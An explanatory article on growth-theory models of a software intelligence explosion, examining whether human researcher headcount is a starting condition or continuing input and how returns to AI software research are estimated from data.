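# Human researchers in models of a software intelligence explosion: starting condition or continuing input?

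## What do these models count as research input, and why must it keep growing?

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems are improving AI software, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Software here means everything other than more compute that makes AI better: algorithms, training data, training methods, and the tools that developers build around a trained model. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work, and the leading companies hired more of them every year. The conjecture is that once AI systems take over the work, better software will amount to more or better researchers, so progress will speed itself up.

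Economists and AI forecasters model a software intelligence explosion with a small family of equations from economic growth theory. In these models, growth in the number of human researchers drives much of the progress before AI takes over the research. Much of the evidence about how hard software is to improve also comes from counts of researchers. Once AI does the research, the number of human researchers can drop out of the equations altogether. Whether that is realistic depends first on what the equations count as research input.

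### The law of motion

The models represent the level of AI software as a single number, S. In Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), S doubles when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI becomes more capable or faster by an amount that helps AI research just as much. Davidson and Houlden concede that converting a smarter AI into an equivalent number of extra copies requires speculative assumptions.

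A law of motion is an equation for the speed at which something changes. The one for software is:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which software improves. R is research input, meaning all the labour and equipment used to develop software at that moment, and a is a constant that fixes the units. Most of the argument about explosions concerns the two exponents.

λ (lambda) measures how far parallel work duplicates itself, an effect that economists call stepping on toes. Doubling R multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice the research gives twice the pace. If λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses, twice the research gives a pace only about 52% faster, because some teams run the same experiment and others sit waiting for the same result. Nobody has a firm figure for λ, and it may differ with the horizon: doubling a research staff within a year probably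 wastes more effort than doubling it over a decade.

β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

With research input fixed, every doubling of software divides the growth rate by 2^β. Forethought's median assumptions imply β = 0.25, so each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before. If β were 0, past discoveries would neither help nor hinder new ones, and a fixed research effort would keep software growing exponentially at a constant rate.

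Research input itself combines labour and machines:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L is cognitive labour, the work of thinking up, coding and interpreting research, whether people or AI systems do it. C is experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. Doubling both L and C doubles R. Doubling L alone multiplies R by 2^α, or about 1.4 when α is one half.

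There are two ways to set α. Forethought treats it as cognitive labour's share of software progress, which it assumes is a half. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the weight on each input equals that input's share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models, though training costs are not the same as research costs. They also divide the inputs more finely than Forethought does, into human researchers, AI researchers running on inference compute (the computing power that runs trained models), and experiment compute. Forethought includes AI researchers in L.

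Multiplying powers of L and C means assuming that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. A 10% rise in labour then always raises research input by a fixed percentage, however little compute each researcher has. Davidson and Houlden flag this as an important assumption, and much of the dispute over software intelligence explosions is about whether it holds.

### Why a constant effort slows down

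The law of motion comes from a change that the economist Charles Jones made to growth theory. The models that economists favoured around 1990 in effect set β to zero, which made the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. A country that permanently doubled its research staff would then permanently double its growth rate. In one article, Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research had been rising exponentially while growth rates had stayed roughly flat. A companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), changed the equation to fit this evidence. Research still produces growth in the new version, but the long-run rate depends only on quantities that economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

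The same result for software takes two steps. Growth in S is steady only if the right-hand side of the growth equation stays constant, so R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as S^β. The first rises at λ times the growth rate of R, the second at β times the growth rate of S. Setting them equal and writing out R gives the steady growth rate:

steady growth of S = λ · (α · growth of L + (1−α) · growth of C) / β

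Software growth tends towards this rate from above or below. If software grows faster than this, S^β grows faster than R^λ, so growth slows. If it grows more slowly, growth speeds up.

The levels of L and C do not appear in the formula. A laboratory with ten thousand researchers and one with a thousand approach the same growth rate if their staff and compute grow by the same percentages each year. Doubling the staff once, with no change in the later rate of hiring, speeds up progress only temporarily. With Forethought's values, the pace jumps by 23% and then the extra speed fades, but software eventually becomes about 2.3 times better than it would otherwise have been and keeps that lead. To raise the growth rate permanently, the laboratory has to keep expanding its staff at a higher percentage rate.

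If L and C both stop growing, the formula gives a steady rate of zero. That does not mean progress halts. With R constant, the law of motion has an exact solution, in which g₀ is the growth rate at the moment the inputs freeze and t is the time since:

S(t) = S(0) · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β)

With labour and compute frozen, software improves as a power of time, without limit, but its growth rate falls steadily, as g₀ divided by (1 + β · g₀ · t). Suppose software starts out doubling every three months and β is 0.25. After a year it has improved about eightfold, compared with sixteenfold at the original pace. After five years it has improved about 400-fold, compared with a millionfold. A further doubling then takes more than a year.

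How much this matters depends on whether β is above zero, and the best-known evidence comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort and results in semiconductors, crops, medicine and a large sample of firms. Their leading case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace, about 35% a year, held from 1971 on, while research effort in the industry rose 18-fold. If effort alone had set the growth rate, chips would have been improving 18 times faster by the end. The 2020 version in the *American Economic Review* keeps the 18-fold figure. The figure depends on which firms' spending is counted, but even the most conservative measure in the working paper gives a factor of 8.

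Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "researchers" in that figure by adding up the research budgets of some forty chip and equipment makers and dividing by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so it counts spending on laboratory equipment as if it were spending on people. In the notation used here, they measured something close to R, and a reader who takes the 18-fold rise for a rise in H, the number of human researchers, will misjudge what people alone contributed.

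The working paper finds that research effort across the United States economy has to double about every 13 years just to keep growth where it is. The estimates of β are 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. (They assume λ = 1, and a smaller λ would shrink them in proportion.) Yet research productivity, the growth per researcher, fell faster in chips, by 6.8% a year against 5.3% for the whole economy. Chips have milder diminishing returns, but the industry's research effort grew so much faster that it used up the easy ideas sooner. The formula fits the chip figures, since effort growing at about 7% a year, divided by 0.2, gives growth of 35% a year.

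The finding is partly a matter of definition, since Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas. They remark that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They also allow that established firms may have shifted towards research that protects their market position, which would lower measured productivity without making ideas harder to find. Neither point comes close to reconciling β = 0 with the 18-fold gap in chips. In the software models, any positive β is enough to slow the progress of a fixed research staff on fixed compute.

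### The return to software research

λ and β are hard to estimate separately. Their ratio is easier, and for most questions about explosions the ratio is enough. From the steady-growth formula, software grows λ/β times as fast as research input. So in the time it takes research input to double, software doubles λ/β times. This is the return to software research, r:

r = λ/β = the number of times software doubles when research input doubles

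Strictly, the input is cumulative, the total of all research done so far. Under steady exponential growth, yearly input and the running total double in the same time, so either gives the same r. Cunningham and colleagues prove that the ratio of the growth rates of software and research input equals r exactly when software grows at a constant rate. They treat the ratio as a good approximation when that rate is nearly constant, which lets r be measured from the trends in software and input.

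Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats research effort as a single quantity and defines r as λ/β. In Forethought's version, labour is only part of the input, and the relevant case is when labour doubles but experiment compute does not. The return on labour alone, which Forethought labels r_cog, is smaller, at αλ/β. Forethought's median values are 2.4 for r and 1.2 for r_cog. If compute played no part in research, α would be 1 and r_cog would equal r.

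While people do the research, nothing dramatic happens when r passes 1. A higher r means faster steady growth from the same hiring. The number 1 becomes a threshold only when software produces its own research input, so that twice the software means twice the research labour:

- If the return on that labour is 2, a doubling of research labour yields two doublings of software, and so four times the original labour for the next round.
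- If the return is 0.5, a doubling of research labour yields half a doubling of software, and so only 1.4 times the original labour for the next round.

In the first case, each round of progress leads to a larger one, so growth accelerates. In the second, growth dies out. At exactly 1, software grows at a constant exponential rate even if nobody adds any other input.

### Where headcount enters

Everything so far holds whoever supplies the labour. Two short equations for L give two very different worlds. In the first, the labour is human:

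L = H, with H growing at a rate set from outside the model

Companies hire according to their revenue, their investors and the supply of graduates, regardless of software progress. Headcount growth therefore stays permanently on the right-hand side of the steady-growth formula. If hiring slows in year ten, software progress slows afterward. Headcount is a continuing input here because its later growth keeps changing the pace of software progress.

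In the second world AI systems do all the research, and better software means proportionally more research labour:

L = d · S

The constant d converts units of software into units of research labour. With experiment compute fixed, the growth equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(αλ−β)

H no longer appears in the model. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−αλ) times as long as the last, so doublings get faster if αλ > β, which is again the condition r_cog > 1. Forethought's model of the period after full automation has this form. Human researchers can still affect how the process begins. They wrote the software that AI starts from, so a larger staff in earlier years brings the handover forward. Their work also affects the constants, which Forethought sets from growth rates at the starting moment. After that, hiring or dismissing researchers makes no difference to the path, so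 headcount is at most a starting condition.

When a value of r is estimated from decades of human research, the forecast applies it to research done by AI. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that human and AI research inputs act on the existing stock of software in the same way. If an extra hour of AI research runs into diminishing returns at a different point than an extra hour of human research, the historical r is the wrong number for the forecast. Epoch AI warns more narrowly that an equation with labour as its only input overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter a great deal and software progress does not make them much cheaper to run.

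No laboratory today fits either equation. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, which looks like the first world. Those estimates cover whole companies, though, and the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. But AI also does a real part of the work. In a 2026 survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. No company publishes the share of its research budget that goes to such assistance.

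A crude model of such a laboratory adds human labour H and AI labour N, measured in human equivalents, to get total labour L = H + N. The growth rate of L is then the average of the growth rates of H and N, weighted by their shares of L. If the survey answers were accurate and applied to AI researchers, people would still supply 50% to 70% of the cognitive labour, and headcount growth would have that weight in the average. People tend to overstate gains in self-reports, so the human share is probably larger.

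Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. On their calibration, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They consider the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 very likely an overestimate, and even that works out at only about 9% per point since early 2025. They expect the gain per point to rise.

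Another weakness of the simple sum is that it lets an hour of AI work replace any hour of human work, but current systems are much better at writing code than at choosing which experiments are worth the compute. If some part of research still needs people, those people can slow down everything else, even if they supply a small share of the total hours.

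## How do Davidson and Houlden replace human researchers with AI?

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when no research tasks are left for humans, which avoids having to model such tasks. At that point, an AI developer has just deployed ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), Forethought's term for AI that can fully automate AI research. From then on, the simulation tracks only software, and people affect it only through its starting values.

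### Counting AI researchers by the staff they replace

Davidson and Houlden assume that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, which think 30 times as fast as a person and match the average ability of the staff they replace. Cognitive labour therefore rises 900-fold overnight. They specify these numbers because "full automation" could otherwise mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million far better ones.

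The figure of 900 is a compromise. If ASARA meant only a tenfold rise in labour, the simulated explosion would start slowly and last for years, during which growth in compute, which the model leaves out, would in reality speed up progress. If it meant a 100,000-fold rise, much of the explosion would have happened before the simulation began. Davidson and Houlden also expect AI to have different strengths from people, so their working definition is AI that speeds up progress as much as 30 fast copies of each researcher would.

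This definition ties the number of AI researchers to the number of employees, though in practice the limit is how many copies a company's chips can run. In an earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson argue that soon after ASARA, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Suppose two companies own the same chips and can each run 30,000 fast copies. Labour increases 900-fold at a company with 1,000 researchers, but 450-fold at one with 2,000. Automation speeds up the larger company by a smaller multiple because its staff were already doing more.

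After the first day, the rule L = d · S applies. The exchange rate between smarter AI and extra copies is based on how much people differ in ability. In Davidson's example, a researcher one standard deviation above average is worth three average researchers, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that every further standard deviation gives another factor of 1.5, even beyond the most able human. He accepts that no number of average people could do what a genius does, and that literal extra copies would eventually stop helping. He hopes that the errors from ignoring these two limits roughly cancel. Nobody can check this yet, because no one has observed researchers of superhuman ability.

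### The doubling-time rule

Davidson and Houlden then turn the growth equation into a rule for how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r_cog − 1))

The exponent is β − αλ in another form, where p stands for αλ. Doubling research labour therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. Davidson and Houlden prefer this form because there is evidence on r_cog, the return on labour alone, but little on β by itself.

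Whether doublings get shorter or longer still depends only on r_cog, and p affects only the size of the change. With p at 0.3, an r_cog of 3.6 makes each doubling 14% shorter than the last, and an r_cog of 0.4 makes each one 37% longer.

If r_cog stayed fixed above 1, software would improve infinitely in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden therefore set a ceiling, the best software that a given amount of compute could support. They subtract the same amount from r_cog after every doubling of software, so that it reaches zero exactly at the ceiling. If r_cog starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after one sixth of the doublings between ASARA and the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. If it starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for nearly three quarters of them. They acknowledge that returns could instead fall sharply early on or stay high until software is close to the ceiling.

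The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges, many times over:

| Input | Low | Median | High | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | Pace on the first day, relative to the pace under human researchers |
| Return on research labour (r_cog) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Whether later doublings get shorter or longer |
| Effect of more parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | How strongly they do so |
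| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | How long the gains can last |

The first three have log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up is as likely to fall between 2 and 8 as between 8 and 32.

All of these numbers start from estimates about people. The 1.2 began as an estimate of how many times software had doubled for each doubling of the number of human researchers, which Davidson and Houlden then adjusted several times. To estimate the distance to the ceiling, they assume that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 computing operations and that training ASARA takes 10^28. ASARA would therefore learn about 10^4 times less efficiently than a person, though they allow for a gap of 10^2 to 10^6. They then guess that better data and better learning algorithms could make software 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than the brain.

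### The first doublings

Davidson and Houlden start the simulation at the recent pace of software progress, which they assume is a doubling every three months. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training AI models doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements that developers make after training, then to three because they measure software in research labour, which gains more from a smarter model than from one that is only cheaper.

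Human researchers set that three-month pace in the early 2020s. It reflects the size of their research staffs, the compute they had for experiments, and the software they had already built. The first doubling after ASARA takes three months divided by the initial speed-up.

At median values, and ignoring the ceiling, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the one before. The tenth takes a little over eight days, and all ten take about 98. By then software is a thousand times better, which would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. If doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into eleven months, so the model needs the ceiling.

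The ceiling makes the acceleration milder. If it is 44 doublings away, which is eleven years at four doublings a year, the pace peaks about 17% above its first-day value after about eight doublings, then falls. Even if the ceiling is 88 doublings away, the peak is only about a third above the first-day pace. At median values, then, the eightfold jump on the first day raises the pace far more than the feedback loop that follows.

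The starting pace also affects how long the whole explosion takes. If the first doubling takes half as long, so does every later one. The pace that human researchers had reached by the handover therefore changes when each later doubling happens, but not the number of doublings over which progress accelerates.

### How large is the first jump?

Davidson and Houlden calculate that a 900-fold rise in labour, made up of 30 times as many researchers each thinking 30 times faster, speeds up progress 15-fold. The extra researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so they multiply the pace by only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Thinking faster causes no duplication, so it multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. If all the extra labour ran into the same duplication, the pace would rise by a factor of 900^0.3, or about 7.7.

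The distinction between more researchers and faster ones makes sense, but Davidson and Houlden apply it only on the first day. After that, the simulation converts all software gains, including gains in thinking speed, into equivalent parallel copies, and so applies the full penalty for parallel work to them. If some of the later gains came as speed, the feedback would be stronger than in the simulation.

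They treat the 15 as one of several estimates rather than using it directly, and most of the others are opinions. The main survey is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which interviewers spoke to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 copies of every employee, thinking 30 times as fast, had just joined the company, and to estimate how long it would then take to make the progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years.

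The answers varied widely. One researcher thought that three years of progress would take two, a speed-up of 1.5. Another thought that 60 years of progress would take three, a speed-up of 20. A third expected three years of progress in under four months but ten years in three or four, so the gain would be large at first and then shrink. The researchers disagreed even more about particular sources of speed. One guessed that better allocation of staff and computers between projects would give a gain of 5%, while another guessed a factor of 10 to 100.

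Davidson and Houlden take the average of the researchers' overall answers, a factor of 5, and double it to get a tenfold speed-up in software progress, because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software. When the researchers estimated each source of gain separately, the average was 14, which doubles to 28 for software.

The interviews are weak evidence. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own contacts, and the report on the interviews describes the sample as small and biased towards people who expect fast progress. The interviewers also asked the researchers to imagine compute growing at its recent rate, with extra compute to run the AI copies, whereas compute in the simulation does not grow. This difference matters little for the speed-up on the first day, but it makes the answers about ten or thirty years of progress too optimistic for a world with fixed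 hardware.

Other estimates come from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its main measure is a progress multiplier, the speed of algorithmic progress with AI's help relative to the speed of people working alone. Davidson and Houlden use its factor of 5 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the job of the best human coder faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They consider this AI perhaps as capable as ASARA. The figure is 417 for a superhuman researcher, which is well beyond ASARA. A third figure, 21, builds on AI researchers' guesses that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

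A thought experiment also reverses the change, giving a leading AI laboratory 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. If this would cripple its progress, then 30 times more researchers, each thinking 30 times faster, should help a great deal. The idea comes from Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which uses different numbers. Their normal company has 4,000 employees and a year to work. Their slow company has the same total compute but only a week and 800 employees, none better than the normal company's median. They guess that the normal company could match the slow one's output in at most a tenth of its time. Their automated company has 200,000 world-class researchers and 50 years. They expect it to beat the normal company at least tenfold, with a best guess of about 20.

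Davidson and Houlden's formula gives similar numbers. Five times fewer staff with 50 times less time should slow progress by a factor of about 11, and 50 times more of each should speed it up by a factor of about 23, before allowing for the differences in ability. But the agreement is weak evidence, because in a formula with fixed exponents, multiplying labour by some factor always helps exactly as much as dividing by it hurts, and the point in dispute is whether real research behaves this way.

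Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why the symmetry might not hold. A week is a very short time for people to start anything, so some of the slow company's problems would have no counterpart in the automated one. Having a few excellent researchers may also matter more than having a great many. They allow for duplicated work by giving the slow company a fifth of the staff but the automated company 50 times as many. Their main defence of symmetry is to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same number of chips. To them, an ordinary human laboratory would look like the automated company. Unless there is some reason to think that extra labour stops helping at exactly the level of human researchers, the aliens' guess and ours should be about the same.

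The defence is reasonable but leaves out one difference. AI companies have built their methods around their current staff and chips. A company that suddenly lost most of its staff would be slowed both by having fewer people and by methods that no longer suited it. A company that suddenly gained AI researchers would benefit from the extra labour, but its methods would not suit it any better. Losing staff would therefore slow a company more than gaining AI researchers would speed one up, at least until both companies had adapted. The size of this effect depends largely on how well labour can substitute for scarce compute.

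Davidson and Houlden use a median speed-up of 8 in their simulations, below most of these figures, because they think weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives. The 8 is a cautious judgement, and it is close to 900^0.3 only by coincidence.

### What the simulations show

In about 60% of the simulations, software alone produces at least three years of AI progress within one year. In about 20%, it produces at least ten years. A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, from software and compute together, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress. The most rapid scenario, at least ten years of progress in four months, has about a 10% chance.

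Davidson and Houlden illustrate the scale with Greenblatt's guess that six years of progress would take a company from 30,000 AI researchers that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people to 30 million that are superhuman and think 120 times as fast as people.

Much of the one-year result follows from the initial speed-up. If software progress ran at a constant speed after ASARA, a speed-up of more than six would give three years of progress in one year, and a speed-up of more than 20 would give ten. Under the assumed range of 2 to 32, the chances of those speed-ups are 60% and 17%. The full simulations give 56% and 17% before rounding. The feedback loop speeds some runs up and slows others down, and these effects roughly cancel out over a year. The reported 60% therefore depends mostly on Davidson and Houlden's guess about how far ASARA would outpace today's human staff.

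The feedback loop does matter over shorter periods. Making three years of progress in four months would require a constant speed-up of more than 18, which has a 21% chance, but 41% of simulations make that much progress. Making ten years of progress in four months would require a constant speed-up of 60, which is outside the range, but 12% of simulations do so because software in those runs can accelerate a long way before reaching its ceiling.

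### Before the handover

Since ASARA will not arrive all at once, Davidson and Houlden also simulate a "gradual boost". AI speeds up software progress by 10% at first, and its contribution rises steadily over five years to a maximum between 2 and 32, as compute grows by a factor of about 4,000. They also start with a higher median r_cog of 1.7, because the easy improvements have not been used up yet, and put the ceiling farther away.

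| Result | Sudden ASARA | Gradual boost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 24% |

The gradual start leads to a more dramatic explosion because the input values also changed. Davidson has confirmed that with the original values, the gradual version gives a slower explosion.

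The gradual boost is the more interesting variant for the role of human researchers, since it covers the years in which people would still be doing most of the work. It has no variable for headcount, though, and the boost depends only on time and compute. The rule for doubling times is derived from L = d · S, which holds only when AI supplies all the labour, but the simulation applies it from the first day, when AI adds just 10%. At median values, this rule alone shortens the doubling time by more than a quarter over the first four doublings, which take roughly a year. In the human-only version of the same theory, the pace would rise like this only if companies were hiring fast enough or adding enough compute. The rule could stand in for that hiring, but the simulation would then assume that staff numbers grow in step with software, which Davidson and Houlden don't defend. The gradual boost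 is better read as a test of whether the results hold with a slower start than as a model of how AI takes over research from people.

Another variant allows for the time it takes to train each new AI system. Training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, so some of the software gains go into shortening them. The results barely change, with a 57% chance of three years of progress within one year and a 19% chance of ten.

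### After the handover

Davidson and Houlden also explicitly assume that nobody pauses the research to understand what the AI has found, check that it is safe, or assess the legal risk. None of their simulations includes such delays, so all their forecasts describe a company that lets its AI researchers work without waiting for anyone.

At median values the first doubling takes 11.4 days. If each doubling also needed a week of human review during which research stopped, the first would take 18.4 days, and by a rough calculation the eightfold speed-up would shrink to fivefold. With a month of review, the speed-up would be little more than twofold. As research got faster and the doublings shorter, review would take up a larger share of each cycle. The length of a review would presumably depend on how many people were available to do it, which would make headcount a continuing input again.

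Humans may also keep doing other work after ASARA. According to the report on the interviews, maintaining and expanding physical infrastructure, or meeting with stakeholders, might not be automated immediately even with abundant cognitive labour. Davidson and Houlden leave such work out because their model covers only software.

### Does the formality hide guesswork?

When Davidson posted the paper for online discussion, one commenter objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs could justify. The commenter asked why a better learning algorithm should beat the brain's by 3 to 30 times, rather than by 300 or three million. Many of the other inputs rested on similar guesses, or on asking five people at AI companies. The commenter worried that casual readers would see equations and thousands of simulations and conclude that the forecast was based on evidence.

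Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input in several ways. Writing the model down lets others see what follows from their own assumptions, and the paper repeatedly warns against trusting the exact numbers. He conceded that the distance to the ceiling was especially speculative, and removed the word "exactly" from a statement that the paper showed exactly how big the explosion would be.

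Both have a point, but the guesses about the ceiling matter much more for the extreme scenarios than for the moderate one. Another reader noticed that the listed gains over the brain added up to 14 factors of ten at the top end, not the 12 in the paper, which Davidson and Houlden had rounded down to 10. Davidson accepted the correction and reran the simulations with 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

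The moderate forecast depends mostly on the initial speed-up, for which the evidence is a few opinions and a formula with assumed exponents. Whether progress then accelerates or slows depends on r_cog, for which there are at least some data. Davidson takes these data as evidence that r_cog may quite plausibly be below 1 already, in which case progress would start slowing from the first day.

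## How is the return to research estimated from counts of human researchers?

Analysts estimate r_cog from records of how much software improved while the number of human researchers grew. They divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input, which they have nearly always measured by counting people or things that people produce, such as published papers. A forecast of what AI researchers could do without human colleagues therefore depends on staff numbers and author lists.

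### Dividing one growth rate by another

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this division the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and apply it to the American economy, using Bloom and colleagues' series for research effort. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15% a year. Dividing productivity growth by research input growth gives an r of about 0.27, so each doubling of research effort came with roughly a quarter of a doubling in productivity.

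The shortcut can give misleading estimates when growth is uneven and λ is small. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho therefore also fit the whole law of motion to the yearly figures, adding random noise and choosing the exponents that make the observed history most probable. This gives an estimate of 0.25, nearly the same as the shortcut's.

But their fit cannot separate λ from β. If research effort and productivity both grow smoothly, any pair of exponents with the right ratio fits the data about equally well. The two American series have a correlation of 0.974, and the three researchers calculate that 67 years of figures contain as much information about the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

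Erdil and colleagues also could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the amount of research has no effect on productivity. When they repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress. They conclude that the raw data give no particular support to the idea that growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity growth, and that anyone who believes it must have other reasons. There are other good reasons, since somebody has to do the research. But the influence of headcount is then an assumption behind the estimate of r, and a plausible value of r does not confirm it.

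### Epoch's estimates for software

The best data on software come from computer chess. Developers of the open-source chess program Stockfish updated it often between 2013 and 2024, and each update comes with an estimate of the gain in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. Faster computers also raise Elo, so Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could convert these gains into equivalent increases in computing speed, with about 99 points equal to a doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on Fishtest, the system for trying out proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.12.

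The best-measured estimate is based on the number of tests, not a headcount. Each test needs a developer with an idea and computer time to try it, so the number of tests is closer to R than to H. If computer time per developer grew over the decade, the number of tests grew faster than the number of developers, and the return per developer was higher than 0.83.

For four other fields, the input was the number of different authors publishing relevant work. The central estimates were:

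- 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 between the 5th and 95th percentiles
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems
- 1.1 for linear programming, a kind of mathematical optimisation

Each of these estimates uses a single figure for progress, an average growth rate over several years. The law of motion has three unknown constants, which a single figure cannot determine. Erdil and colleagues began with vague assumptions about the constants and adjusted those assumptions to fit the figure. All four central estimates are above 1, but none significantly.

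The estimates also use different measures of progress. An explosion requires AI that needs less compute to run, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. The vision estimate measures the compute needed to train a system to a fixed level of accuracy, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much training data a system needs. Epoch AI warns that neither matches the quantity in the theory, and gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four. Forethought still started its forecasts from the vision estimate, because vision is closer to modern AI.

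### Later estimates

Eth and Davidson's March 2025 report for Forethought uses Epoch's estimates and adds one for algorithms in general. Across many families of algorithms, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year. Over roughly the same decades, the number of American computer programmers grew about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

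They advise treating this figure with great caution, and there are two reasons to trust it even less than they do. First, most programmers and graduates do not design algorithms. Second, close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved, so the median lies just above a large group of values at or near zero. A slightly different selection of algorithms could have put the median, and therefore r, close to zero.

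Eth and Davidson guess that gains from post-training and from new capabilities could each raise r by up to a factor of two. This brings their estimate for software as a whole to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if compute has stopped growing.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), counting papers instead of authors because some researchers produce more than others. They found an r of 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Only the language estimate has an interval entirely above 1.

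Ho and Whitfill do not put much trust in a count based on papers about language, because it misses research from other fields. Modern language models, for instance, use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, and that idea came largely from computer vision. Adding every vision paper to the count would not help, since most have nothing to do with language.

They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They state growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so that 0.69 log points is a doubling every year. OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year, a factor of 2.3, and its spending on compute by about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes two thirds of research spending, which gives it two thirds of the weight:

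research input growth = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Training efficiency for language models grew by about 1.1 log points a year. Dividing this by the combined growth of research staff and compute gives an r of 0.96. Staff growth makes up only about a quarter of that combined growth. Dividing by staff growth alone would have given 1.3, so including compute moves r from above the threshold of 1 to below it.

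Even 0.96 overstates the return in an explosion where compute is fixed and only labour grows. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, the return on labour alone is a third of r. That reduces 0.96 to about 0.3, the vision estimate to 0.4 and the language estimate to 0.6, all well below 1.

The most recent estimate is from October 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts only gains in efficiency, meaning how much less compute AI needs for work it can already do, and treats the growing range of tasks that AI can do separately. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year and staff at the leading laboratories by 0.86, a factor of about 2.4:

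r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 95% interval for the return to research is 0.45 to 2.52. The 0.86 for staff growth averages OpenAI's 0.85 with an estimate, from Epoch's data, that staff across AI laboratories have grown by about 140% a year. The 0.92 for efficiency growth combines four estimates. Half the weight is on the fall in the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, after subtracting hardware improvements (1.17). The other half is split equally between the fall in the compute needed to train language models (0.99), the fall in the compute needed to train vision systems (0.92), and the part of the gain in language models that does not depend on using more compute (0.09).

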